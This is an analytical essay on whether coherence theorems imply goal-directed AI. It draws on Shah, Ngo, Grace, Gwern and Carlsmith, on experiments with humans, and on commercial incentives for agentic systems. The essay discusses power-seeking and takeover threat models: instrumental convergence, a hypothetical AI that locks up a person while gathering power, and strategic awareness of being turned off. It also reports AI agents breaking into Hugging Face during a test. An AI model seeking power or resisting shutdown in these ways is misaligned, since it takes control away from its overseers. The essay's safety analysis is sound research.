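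A superintelligent system that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to guard against breakdowns and gather spare parts, and Shah accepts that it would be a threat. But the robot with the random number generator isn't trying to twitch. If it breaks down after an hour, its behaviour fits a different utility function, one that assigns the highest value to an hour of twitching followed by a breakdown. It is also hard to see how a trader could exploit the robot, since it has nothing that anyone would ordinarily call a preference.

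An obvious objection is that the robot is stupid, while the basic case is about superhuman systems. Shah replies that a system could have a model of the world good enough to predict the effects of any intervention and still choose its actions without using that model. He fully agrees that nobody would build such a system, but says that the argument now depends on what people build, and no longer on intelligence alone.

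Shah separates two reasons for expecting goal-directed AI: that intelligence by itself implies goals, and that humans are particularly likely to build systems with goals. He disputes only the first, and about a year later he wrote that he did think people were likely to build goal-directed agents. He thinks the theorems describe how an agent that already has goals should think, and that the case for AI risk rests on intuitions and empirical claims, which may well be right.

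In the same discussion he gave a reason to be suspicious of any argument that gets from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to human extinction. Most of the axioms concern gambles, so in a universe without chance, where an AI could predict exactly what will happen, they would require little more than transitivity. If advanced AI is dangerous in our universe, it should be dangerous in that one too, but it would be very odd if so little were enough to show that the AI will kill everyone.

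Shah thinks the theorem is better understood as a result about how briefly an agent's choices can be described. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so describing an arbitrary agent's choices takes 45 entries, but if its preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. If the options include lotteries over those outcomes, there are infinitely many pairs, but ten numbers are enough to describe an agent that satisfies the axioms. The theorem doesn't restrict what those numbers are, and whether an AI is dangerous depends mainly on which outcomes have the high ones.

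This also affects step two of the basic case, where a slightly wrong goal leads to catastrophe. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to some histories of the universe and 0 to the rest, and one entry is wrongly changed to 1, for a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The worst this slight error can cause is a stubbed toe. The usual examples of catastrophe involve errors about something general, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality. Those errors occur in a narrow and unusual set of utility functions, the ones that already look like goals.

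### Histories and snapshots

Shah's construction works because U can depend on everything that has happened, including the agent's own actions. A utility function could instead rank *world states*, each of which describes the world at a single moment. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies in both cases, because it places no restriction on what counts as an outcome.

Whether money pumps work depends on whether the agent's preferences are over world states or whole histories. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo takes Omohundro's example of a traveller going in circles and adds prices. Each leg costs $50, from San Francisco to San Jose, on to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. If only world states matter to the traveller, the trip is a pure loss, because the traveller ends up back at the start with $150 less. If whole histories matter, the traveller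 may simply prefer a round trip to an afternoon at home, in which case the $150 paid for something the traveller wanted. The same goes for an agent that values a particular sequence of fruit trades for its own sake.

Yudkowsky evidently means preferences about states of the world, or something close to them, since he treats circular preferences as a defect. But Ngo knows of no coherence theorem that requires an agent's preferences to be about states, and he doubts that such preferences would be sensible. Someone might want to write a book that finds at least one reader in each year of the next millennium. Nobody could tell from the state of the world at any one time whether the writer had succeeded, because records of earlier years may be lost or forged. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song, and who would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely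 believing they had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises also have preferences about more than the final state of the world, and so would an AI service whose designers limit the time and resources it may spend on a task.

Restricting utility to states still doesn't guarantee the result. The axioms describe an agent's preferences at one moment, about choices that are mostly hypothetical, but Yudkowsky's prediction is about how a machine will visibly behave over time. Nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes home slightly older and with memories of Berkeley, and might prefer this new state to the old one. Similarly, if you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, most people would call your preferences inconsistent. Strictly, though, you have chosen between different things, since you now remember refusing. People ignore such details,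 but no theorem requires an AI to do so.

Ngo later lost confidence in his original definitions and rewrote the argument, keeping its main conclusion. The revised version adds two more reasons why an agent that looks incoherent may not be. First, an agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without going against its preferences. Second, whether behaviour is coherent depends on what the agent believed, which an observer has to guess. Perhaps the traveller thought a fortune was waiting in Berkeley, found nothing there, and went home. Strange enough starting beliefs can make sense of any finite stretch of behaviour. We could rule out excessive indifference and unreasonable beliefs, but none of the theorems contains the terms "excessive" or "unreasonable". Ngo would stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and talk openly about goal-directedness instead, which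 is vague but at least doesn't exclude goals that people actually have.

A commenter on Ngo's essay tried to defend the argument by defining outcomes more coarsely. Two histories would count as the same outcome if no process that shapes or selects agents would treat them differently. Nobody cares whether the robot twitches left-right-right or right-left-left, so both sequences would be one outcome, and no utility function could rank the robot's actual twitches above the alternatives. This is a reasonable proposal, and decision theorists normally do think of outcomes as coarse and as something people might care about. The robot would still count as a utility maximiser, because it maximises a function that is indifferent between all the coarse outcomes, but a rule against such functions would exclude it. Ngo replied that anyone who appeals to facts about what matters to designers and in training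 is no longer relying much on coherence.

Another reply is that we can sometimes find out what a system would do in situations it never meets. If we knew how an agent would choose between any two lotteries, we could see whether its choices violated the axioms. Shah conceded that in this case, saying that the agent maximises expected utility would not be an empty claim. He still doesn't think this shows that the agent would be dangerous, because it could satisfy every axiom and have a utility function that makes it harmless.

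Some results explicitly assume that the agent's preferences are about outcomes. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) concerns an agent that moves between states, where the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. The values it considers depend only on the state at some final time, so they can't express a preference for one route to that state over another.

However, in judging whether an agent is dangerous, the important question is whether it cares how the rest of the world turns out, not whether its utility function is over histories or states. A powerful maximiser that wanted people to read a certain book every year for a thousand years would have a utility function over histories, and resources, security and its own survival would all be useful to it. The twitching robot is harmless because its utility function just assigns high utility to each movement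 it makes, so it never has a reason to arrange anything in advance.

### Whether simple utility functions change the picture

U is obviously contrived, because it is as long as the behaviour it describes and nobody could use it to predict the robot's next twitch. Shah himself expects an agent that explicitly calculates with a utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. A function that fits inside a machine has to be fairly simple, and simple functions seem especially likely to produce behaviour that looks goal-directed.

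Ronny Fernandez turned this thought into a definition. He agrees that Shah's argument is sound but thinks it misses a connection between maximising utility and being goal-directed. He says a system seems goal-directed to you if your best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising some utility function. You could predict a chess program's moves by working through its source code with pencil and paper, but you would do better to ask what you would play if you wanted to win. Asking what the twitching robot wants doesn't help you predict what it will do.

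Fernandez also offers a version that depends less on the observer. On this version, a system is goal-directed if the shortest computer program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as a maximiser. The twitching robot doesn't qualify. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it just as well as one that simulates the universe, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement with the highest value according to U, and the first program is far shorter. The answer depends somewhat on the programming language, but switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of lines.

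Shah objected that the version about the observer covers too much. Many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, but they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. One answer is that the definition should also cover mice, which are goal-directed but not dangerous, and that the danger grows with the power of the maximiser in your best model. That seems right, but it means that an argument for danger has to rely heavily on facts about how powerful the system is and what it pursues. The version about short programs avoids the laptop problem, because the relatives' model is not the best one available.

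Fernandez has probably identified the property that people care about. But to show that a future AI has it, we would need to know that a goal is the best summary of the AI's behaviour, and the axioms guarantee only that some utility function fits that behaviour. Fernandez expects most systems more intelligent than us to meet the stricter condition, but he left the argument for another occasion.

The commenter who repaired Shah's construction thought that physical limits might provide an argument for goal-directedness. A policy that responds arbitrarily to every history needs an enormous table. If a machine receives one bit of information per second, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible histories after five minutes, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real machines must therefore behave much more regularly, but regular behaviour need not be goal-directed. Shah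 again gave the example of the twitching robot, which needs only a random number generator and some motors.

Perhaps harmless utility functions are rare. Alex Turner proved similar results for agents that assign values to states. Suppose going left leads to one final state, going right offers a choice of three, and we draw a value for each of the four states at random. The best state is on the right three times out of four, so a maximiser will usually go right. In larger problems, most far-sighted agents move towards positions from which they can reach many final states, which is a form of seeking power.

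The result depends on what we assign values to. If we instead assign random values to sequences of the robot's movements, then over ten seconds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, each equally likely to have the highest value, so a typical maximiser of a random function over movements looks just like the twitching robot. Turner acknowledged that nobody will choose an AI's goals at random, though he thought the theorems still reveal a good deal about the underlying pressures. The theorems support instrumental convergence for agents that care about states, but they can't establish that an AI will be such an agent.

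Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thinks Yudkowsky's original argument was that *if* an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it. On her reading, he never meant to derive goals from coherence. Omohundro's work on the drives of AI systems also fits this reading, since he counts something as an artificial intelligence only if it has goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Kosoy grants that the conditional claim is of little use unless we also restrict the utility functions, and she takes this as a sign that researchers need better assumptions than those of the standard theorems. If her reading is right, Shah refuted something that Yudkowsky didn't believe. Shah answered that readers end up believing it anyway. Grace replied to Shah that coherence arguments can still make goal-directed behaviour more likely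 without guaranteeing it.

### The missing premise

In a 2026 comment on Shah's 2018 essay, Yudkowsky rejected the objection outright. He argued that reinforcement learning in almost any environment that scores later outcomes would remove an AI's cyclic preferences, because an AI that goes in circles wastes effort and scores badly. Evolution does the same to animals, he said, which is why most of them behave in daily life as if they had ranked desires. An AI could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would remove that preference long before the AI became capable of anything impressive.

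Yudkowsky's example of an impressive feat was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an evaluation organisation, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the company in July during a cybersecurity test. He suggests that agents that spent their effort on pointless loops could not have done it.

This is a good argument about training, but it doesn't refute Shah's point. Shah said only that the theorems don't rule out AI systems that come to value circular trades. Yudkowsky rules them out with an extra fact, that the environment grades outcomes. The grading also determines which circles count as wasteful. An AI that learns to drive in a racing game and earns points for every lap will keep circling for as long as the game allows, and training will make it better at doing so.

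A reply to Yudkowsky separated the argument into two premises:

1. Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply.
2. If outcomes are what matters to an agent, then at the limit of competence it will seek resources, protect itself, and do the other things that make maximisers dangerous.

An agent has *outcome preferences* if it cares how the world turns out, rather than which actions it takes along the way. The reply gives an extreme example of an agent without them, whose only desire is to avoid all planning and act at random from moment to moment. Even the most competent possible version of this agent would be no more dangerous than the twitching robot. Coherence arguments can support at most the second premise. They show what an agent has to do to avoid losing things it values, and an agent that values only acting on a whim doesn't need resources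 or even to survive until next week.

The reply acknowledges that Yudkowsky's comment contains a good candidate for the first premise: developers already train AI systems by grading the results they achieve, and will probably continue to. Competition between developers, or a single careless developer, might also supply the premise. The reply's author strongly expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but objects that Yudkowsky has tended to assume this without argument, even though critics could dispute it.

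Part of the disagreement was about what "coherence arguments" means. One participant insisted that the term has always covered a broad family of arguments, including the one about training, and that critics keep narrowing it to a version they can easily refute. Under the broad definition, some coherence arguments do support goal-directedness, but they do so because they include the premise about outcomes, and anyone who uses the term this way still has to defend that premise.

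A small change in what an agent cares about can make a large practical difference. Another example from these discussions is a superintelligent AI that wants a certain person to have power in the distant future. Its best plan might be to lock the person up somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible for itself, and hand it over later. If the AI instead wants the person to hold power continuously from now on, it would presumably have to accept that person's corrections today. Both versions of the AI could be perfectly coherent, so testing whether they can be money-pumped would not tell them apart, even though the difference matters a great deal for safety.

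The two-premise reply also gives the example of a class of teenagers trading in a pretend stock market. None of them cares about finishing the lesson with a lot of fake money, but they care a great deal about making share prices briefly show numbers they find funny, such as 69 or 666. The market will be full of large, obvious opportunities for riskless profit that nobody takes. A theorist who assumed that traders don't throw money away, and so predicted consistent prices, would be wrong because these traders don't mind losing it.

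The response was that the jokers would soon run out of money. The remaining traders would be the pupils who happened to follow more coherent procedures, even if none of them had set out to be coherent. Markets select for coherence whatever the participants want, and other competitive settings might select for coherent AI systems in the same way.

That response is stronger than it may look, because the jokers do have preferences about outcomes. A pupil who wants the price to read 666 at the end of the lesson needs money to push it there, and so has a reason not to squander it early. But the response assumes that losses in the game reduce a pupil's influence over later play. If the teacher tops up every account each morning, the jokers can carry on all term. For an AI system, the equivalent of running out of money would be getting retrained by its developer or losing its customers. Either could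 well happen to a system that wastes what its developer or customers care about, whether or not the system cares about it too.

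## Coherence as a pressure on systems that already have some goals

Shah's twitching robot shows that any behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility. Grace accepts this but thinks people conclude too much from it. An argument that rules out no behaviour can still make some much more likely than others. In her 2021 essay, she claims that coherence arguments have this effect on systems that already have preferences of some kind, because they give the systems or their makers a reason to remove inconsistencies.

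Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred trading systems all buy and sell at inconsistent prices. Over a year, forty detect their losses and switch to consistent prices, one comes to value its exact sequence of trades for its own sake, and the rest don't change. A system picked at random is then more likely to have consistent prices than it was at the start of the year, even though all three outcomes were possible.

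### Behaviour that only looks consistent

Whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. An observer who invents a utility function to fit its behaviour has not shown that the agent has that utility function. Grace gives the example of Assistant-Bot, which arranges a gym membership for its user in three steps:

1. It offers to buy a membership for $5 a week.
2. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership, which adds morning classes.
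3. It accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings.

The user now pays $6 a week for a membership instead of $5 for the basic one. The only extra feature is morning classes, which the user can't attend, so the user wastes $52 a year.

An observer could still describe this as coherent if Assistant-Bot wanted exactly this sequence of actions, liked agreeing to things, or would rather keep talking to the gym's sales bot. But suppose it only wants its user to have a gym membership, preferably a better one, and more money. In step two it treated the morning classes as worth at least $2 a week, and in step three it gave them up for $1. No single value for the classes fits both choices. Assistant-Bot is wasting money by its own standards, so it has a reason to change how it chooses.

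Grace also imagines two cars parked in driveways, with a couple in each. One couple enjoy sitting in theirs. The other couple are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but only the second is likely to drive off, once its couple settle their argument. The hidden conflict is real, and knowing about it helps predict what will happen.

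### Three routes to consistency

A theorem doesn't change a machine just by being true. Grace names three ways in which the losses it describes could make AI systems more coherent:

- The agent repairs its own preferences.
- Its makers design it to be more consistent, or a selection process that rewards success makes it so.
- Coherent agents have an advantage in competition with incoherent ones.

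Grace works out only the first route and expects the other two to be similar. But the routes can push in different directions, as another of her examples helps to show. In it, an agent values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. This is odd but not inconsistent, so the agent has no reason of its own to change.

Its owner may have one. If the owner has just refused to trade thirteen blue balls for a red one, and the agent then trades fifteen because it is Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better. A competitor could also sell the agent a red ball for fourteen blue balls on Tuesday, buy it back for eleven on Wednesday, and gain three blue balls a week. If agents need blue balls to stay in business, agents like this one will become rare, even though their preferences satisfy every axiom.

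Self-repair needs several things to go right. AI Impacts lists four conditions:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it is a relationship between many preferences that the agent can't easily inspect.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to give the problem priority.
- The agent treats the loss as a reason to become coherent. It could instead infer that losing money is good, since it lost the money through a series of exchanges that were each good.
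- The agent is able to alter its own preferences.

Assistant-Bot could easily fail the first condition. If it handles each offer in a separate conversation and remembers only the current price, it will never compare the $6 membership with the $5 one. AI Impacts therefore says that the pressure toward coherence exists, but "for all we know, so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

### Where repair would lead

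Grace thinks some results of a system becoming more coherent are much more likely than others, although in principle the result could be anything, including a twitching robot. She imagines a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. It might buy a red ball for fifteen and later sell it for ten, losing five blue balls. If it repairs its preferences, it will probably settle on a price in that range, such as twelve. Once it buys only at twelve or less and sells only at twelve or more, it can no longer lose blue balls this way. It is much less likely to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue choices, or something unrelated, such as red squares.

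Grace also expects agents to pursue their goals more forcefully once their inconsistencies are repaired, because they waste less effort undoing their own work. This should be true of individual agents as well as on average, provided they still want roughly what they wanted before. An agent that replaced an incoherent interest in balls with a coherent wish to ride a dolphin might achieve very little in a world with many balls and no dolphins. But AI systems probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, so Grace expects repair to make them pursue those things more consistently and shrewdly. She offers these claims as plausible hypotheses and gives no measurements.

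The ball trader's loss is a weaker reason to settle on one price than it looks. The trader has a preferential gap, so it could also use Thornley's policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After turning down the chance to keep fifteen blue balls, it would refuse to sell the red ball for ten. It would avoid the loss and still have no preference across the whole range of prices.

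If Grace's hypotheses are right, repair makes behaviour more concerted, but they give much less reason to expect more open-ended means or a longer reach. A system whose goal is a high bank balance at the end of the year would waste fewer trades after repair, but its goal wouldn't extend to the following year. Grace expects a system's goals to survive repair mainly because repaired systems resemble what they were before. That resemblance is also a reason to expect the limits on those goals to survive.

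However, some of a system's limits might be inconsistent with its other choices. Suppose a sales system refuses to mislead a customer for a gain of $1,000 but misleads another in much the same way for $100. It could become consistent by deciding that honesty is always worth more than $1,000, or that it is never worth more than $100. Either would satisfy the axioms, but the second would make the system more dangerous.

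### A repair that fails

An agent can also try to become coherent and fail. In 2022 Grace gave the example of an agent with these preferences, where ">" means "better than" and "=" means "as good as":

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse. They are better in a direct comparison. But pears beat apples, apples beat bananas, and bananas are as good as oranges, so by that route pears come out ahead. The agent tries to fix this by lowering the value of oranges to that of pears. If bananas keep their old place above pears, they are now better than oranges too:

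apples > bananas > oranges = pears > apples

After the repair, the agent still has three strict preferences and one tie, and they still form a loop. Suppose a trader charges the agent one cent for each swap to a fruit it strictly prefers and nothing for swaps between tied fruits. The trader can take three cents per round, the same as before the repair. If the agent lowers bananas along with oranges, the loop becomes apples > bananas = oranges = pears > apples, and the trader gets two cents per round. To stop losing money, the agent has to break the loop, for example by deciding that apples are better than pears after all.

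Grace suspects that repairs like this are rarer than helpful ones, but says she doesn't know. An agent that could see all four fruits at once would probably spot the problem, but one that has many thousands of preferences and notices conflicts one pair at a time might move its inconsistencies around for a long time.

### What the argument takes for granted

In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah replied that she had misunderstood what he was arguing against. He thinks her argument works if an agent cares about things and those things are probably fairly simple. He had been attacking only the idea that intelligence by itself implies goals, and wrote that he used to hear arguments that amounted to this pretty frequently.

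Grace responded that coherence gives a weakly goal-directed system a reason to become strongly goal-directed, but that something else has to explain why the system has any goals. Shah basically agreed, and said he wanted to draw attention to the inference from being intelligent to being weakly goal-directed, an inference he considers relatively weak.

Shah found it plausible, for example, that a superintelligent expert system (a program that answers questions by applying a large store of expert knowledge) wouldn't care about anything. He also thought it questionable at best to describe GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, as caring about things. That description seems more reasonable for the newer agents that spend a simulated year trying to make money, although their goal comes from their instructions.

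Some of the confusion came from the word "imply", which in ordinary speech can mean "make likely". Another commenter suggested "entail", and Shah's essay is now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

Grace and Shah also agreed that nobody knows how the pressure varies between a system with no goals and an ideal maximiser. It might become substantial as soon as a system has any goals, or it might stay weak until the system is close to being a maximiser. This matters for the basic case because, if the pressure is weak over most of the range, a system with a few loose drives could stay as it is indefinitely.

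Ngo's more basic objection is that Grace never explains what an agent's own preferences are, though her argument depends on distinguishing them from the preferences an observer might read into its behaviour. In a footnote, she tentatively suggests that something inside a system might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. But this defines preferences by behaviour again, so Ngo thinks it is open to Shah's original criticism. He says he doesn't know what Grace's claim about reform means, and doesn't think anyone else does either, but he doesn't believe it is false.

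Ngo compares expected utility to the health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. Someone could prove that, in a certain class of games, having more health points is always good. Real people can also die from too much damage, but that doesn't tell us what their health points are. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would be a big step forward if someone proved that doctors should use something like health points to decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that this could help doctors set priorities, but thought it would go badly if they tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible. Understanding a liver requires knowing about cells and tissues, and he thinks understanding goals similarly requires knowing about concepts, instincts and desires.

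The example of the couples in the cars doesn't fully answer Ngo. Each person in the quarrelling couple can tell us what they want, but nobody has yet said what the corresponding parts of an AI system are. Grace acknowledges some of this difficulty. An incoherent agent's preferences can't be consistent numbers attached to everything, because then they would be coherent. They might be separate comparisons between pairs of things, rules linking situations to actions, or noisy feelings about options combined with a few prohibitions. What counts as a repair would differ in each case.

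Ngo's objection weakens the case for self-repair more than the case for the other two routes. The owner of Assistant-Bot doesn't need a theory of the bot's goals to see the extra $52 on the bill, and a rival doesn't need one to profit from an inconsistent trader. But these two routes push the system towards whatever the owner or the market rewards, which may or may not be a consistent version of the system's own goals.

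### How much humans repair

Humans have preferences, can reflect on them, and often try to resolve conflicts between them. If incoherence creates strong pressure to become coherent, we should see its effects in humans. Grace observes that people have not become coherent over hundreds of thousands of years, and that they are "insistently incoherent" about the Allais paradox.

In the version described earlier, most people take a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but switch to the $5 million gamble when both probabilities are halved. No utility function fits both choices. A person can become consistent by reversing either preference, and the axioms don't determine which one.

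The French economist Maurice Allais discovered the paradox in 1952. According to Mongin (2018), people hesitated to accept it because it challenged the standard hypothesis about how people make decisions under risk. Leonard Savage, whose theorem rules out the paradoxical choices, made them himself when he first saw the problem. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (2021) recounts that he then convinced himself he had made an error.

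Economists have tested whether other people would correct themselves as Savage did. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people decide whether a rule such as transitivity should make certain choices for them. The participants next chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The experimenters then showed them any conflicts between their choices and the rules they had picked. Participants picked the standard axioms about 85% of the time, but deliberately silly rules, such as a reversed version of transitivity, only about 10% of the time. When they had broken a rule they wanted to follow, they changed their lottery choices in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. They left just over a third of the conflicts as they were, even though correcting them was easy.

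Later work suggests that self-repair is weaker than it seemed, especially for Independence, the axiom that people violate in the Allais paradox. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the experiment and ran a new one with 451 people. They found that people regard violations of transitivity as mistakes, and likewise violations of the rule that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. They found no evidence that people regard violations of Independence as mistakes.

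Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the silly rules, whose presence might have made the standard ones look better by contrast. They also used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. One lottery offers a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9. The other is worse because it offers the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9. But the two lotteries pay out on different draws, so someone who picks the better one has a 20% chance of getting nothing on a draw where the worse one would have paid €30. People who want to avoid that regret may choose the worse lottery on purpose. Herweg and colleagues classed about 70% of the violations that had a clear interpretation as intentional and 30% as mistakes. Intentional violations were more common than mistakes even for transitivity, which conflicts with what Bayle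 and colleagues found.

People respond much faster when inconsistency costs them money. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, reviewed 107 articles on money pumps and found no demonstration of a person being continually exploited through cyclic choices. They did find four studies that made people pay for a related inconsistency called a preference reversal. Suppose someone prefers lottery ticket A to ticket B but says A is worth $3 and B is worth $5. A trader can sell them B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving them $2 poorer.

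When Cherry, Crocker and Shogren ran trades of this kind in 2003, the reversal rate started at 33%, fell by half after three rounds, and was below 5% after the ninth. In a 1990 experiment by Chu and Chu, one group made 55 reversals before the trading began and one after three trades. This suggests that the pressure toward coherence can be strong when someone profits from incoherence, and that people may stay incoherent about Allais's lotteries mainly because hardly anyone exploits them for money.

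It is hard to infer from this how quickly AI systems would change. Grace points out that computers have quickly managed things that took humans hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. Evolution may also have favoured some apparent incoherence in humans, since hypocrisy can be useful to social animals. And an AI system might be able to inspect and change itself much more easily than a person can, if its makers allow it to.

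### Measuring the pressure

Grace notes that how fast a system would become more coherent is an empirical question. The experiments on preference reversals suggest a way to answer it. Researchers could build a trading agent with a known inconsistency, such as valuing the same goods differently depending on how a seller describes them, and let other traders exploit it. A second copy would face the same choices without being exploited. The difference in how quickly the two copies stop choosing inconsistently would measure the strength of the pressure, and researchers could repeat the test with losses of different sizes.

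The same set-up could help distinguish the routes to consistency. To study self-repair, researchers could vary whether the agent sees a running total of its losses and whether it can edit its own standing instructions. To study selection by makers, they could train copies of the agent with and without a penalty for the losses, and count inconsistent choices at intervals during training. A single score for a model's current consistency would not show whether either process produced it, because the model might just be imitating consistent examples.

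Researchers would also need to check what had changed in the agent. A commenter on Grace's essay suggested that an agent might adopt a narrow fix against one particular money pump, which would relieve the pressure without making the agent coherent in general. Offering the agent trades in unfamiliar goods that could expose the same inconsistency would show whether it had repaired its preferences or only learned to avoid certain trades. Giving it chances to gain from actions outside its usual task, or after its deadline, would show whether becoming more consistent had also led it to use a wider range of means or pursue its goals for longer.

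## Why developers have reason to build agents that pursue goals

Coherence arguments can explain at most why a system that already has goals would pursue them more consistently, so something else has to supply the goals. One candidate is demand. If customers will pay more for systems that pursue objectives, companies will try to make them. In outline:

1. Handing a whole objective to an AI system is worth more to a customer than buying advice on how to achieve it.
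2. Developers compete for customers, so they will sell what is worth more.
3. So developers will train systems to pursue objectives.

Suppose a firm is moving its accounts to new software, which takes 200 steps. An AI system proposes each step, and an employee spends three minutes checking it before the system carries it out. The checks take ten hours in total. If the system needs six seconds per step, its work adds twenty minutes. Letting the system work unchecked would therefore save the firm far more time than making it work instantly.

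Whether the firm should drop the checks depends on what they catch. At $60 an hour, the checks cost $600. If they catch two mistakes that would each have cost $100 to fix, the firm spends $600 to save $200. If each mistake would have cost $1,000, it spends $600 to save $2,000. The first premise is therefore true of only some tasks, but it should become true of more as systems make fewer mistakes.

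The firm could also choose an option in between, where the employee approves the overall plan and inspects the finished accounts, which might take half an hour. That removes most of the delay, and the system still has to do only one job, in a way someone has approved. So the time it takes to check every step is a good reason to sell agents, but a much weaker reason to sell agents that will do anything to reach their objective.

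The overall size of the incentive is hard to estimate. AI Impacts started a page on the question, *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* (2024), but wrote only that systems that seek to satisfy preferences are likely to be commercially desirable in many cases.

### The person as a bottleneck

Holden Karnofsky, who seems to have introduced the idea of tool AI in 2011, used Google Maps as his example. It scores possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to decide. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Since programmers can separate the calculation from the action, Karnofsky thought they could have nearly all the benefits of very advanced AI without letting it act.

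The same separation makes a tool easy to turn into an agent. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* points out that anyone with a good planning tool can tell it to keep proposing actions that make some goal more likely, and to execute each one. The tool might even recommend this. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources its owner controls. The AI is one of those resources and may be far better than the others, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent.

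*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) is probably the fullest statement of the commercial argument. It relies on Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to take up most of the time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, faster software can never make the firm more than twice as fast. A rival without an overseer doesn't have this limit, so its advantage grows as the software improves.

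People may also stop adding anything to what an AI can do alone. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which human players compete with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing, and people chose among the moves it suggested. By around 2007, players were increasingly losing because the opposing program could exploit their mistakes, which were sometimes as simple as clicking on the wrong square. Now people mainly prepare openings before the game.

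YouTube provides a commercial example. It replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one that used reinforcement learning to account for a recommendation's later effects. The work's lead author called this the "largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years", and attributed the improvement to the system's ability to lead users to a different state instead of recommending what was already familiar. So a company gained a lot by moving from prediction to influencing outcomes. But the system could influence users only by choosing which videos to recommend, so its means were far more limited than those of the revenue system that would do anything for money.

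Gwern expects customers to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools. He grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them. Chess may make the case for agents look stronger than it usually is, because the rules fix both the goal and the permitted moves, so a program playing without a human can still make only legal moves. A trading firm that stops approving individual trades, by contrast, still has to decide which markets its software may enter and how much it may lose.

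### Whether acting makes a system more capable

Gwern also claims, more unusually, that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful. His simplest argument is that an agent can always choose not to act, and then it is just a tool. So the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Even if it does learn, a customer who can't tell whether an agent will hold back might sensibly pay more for a tool that cannot act.

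The rest of Gwern's case is about learning. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the melting point of a new material to within one degree, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it tests temperatures at random, it will need something like a thousand tests. If it tests 500 degrees first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, it will need only ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Gwern cites a general result of this kind, that in some simple problems choosing your own examples cuts the number you need for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

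He finds similar gains at every level of machine learning. Networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing and which examples to train on, and when another learning system designs them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained. A robot arm trained only on recordings of random movements might never see a successful grip, whereas one that tries out its own movements can build on those that nearly work.

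Gwern acknowledges that systems making these choices are harder to build, often need far more computation to train, and don't always learn from less data. But he expects their advantage to grow as tasks become harder and more valuable.

The evidence for this part of the argument is good, but it supports less than the word "agent" suggests. A network that selects which part of a photograph to examine does so in order to label the photograph correctly. It doesn't need a goal for what happens to the photograph, or to anything else, afterwards. Most of Gwern's examples are choices about computation and data, and a developer could adopt all of them and still sell a product that only answers questions.

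Learning by acting also doesn't have to happen in the product the customer buys. Makers of self-driving cars gather experience from the whole fleet, train a new version centrally, test it and send it out, rather than having each car learn on its own. A company can therefore get much of the benefit of exploration in its own laboratory or in simulation, and then release a system that does one fixed job.

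### Which tasks need planning

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a more cautious version of the commercial argument. He asks whether people will have incentives to build systems that do *agentic planning*, which means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. He also asks about *strategic awareness*, which a system has if the models it plans with are good enough for it to predict, for example, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo plans but isn't strategically aware, since its model of the world is limited to the board.

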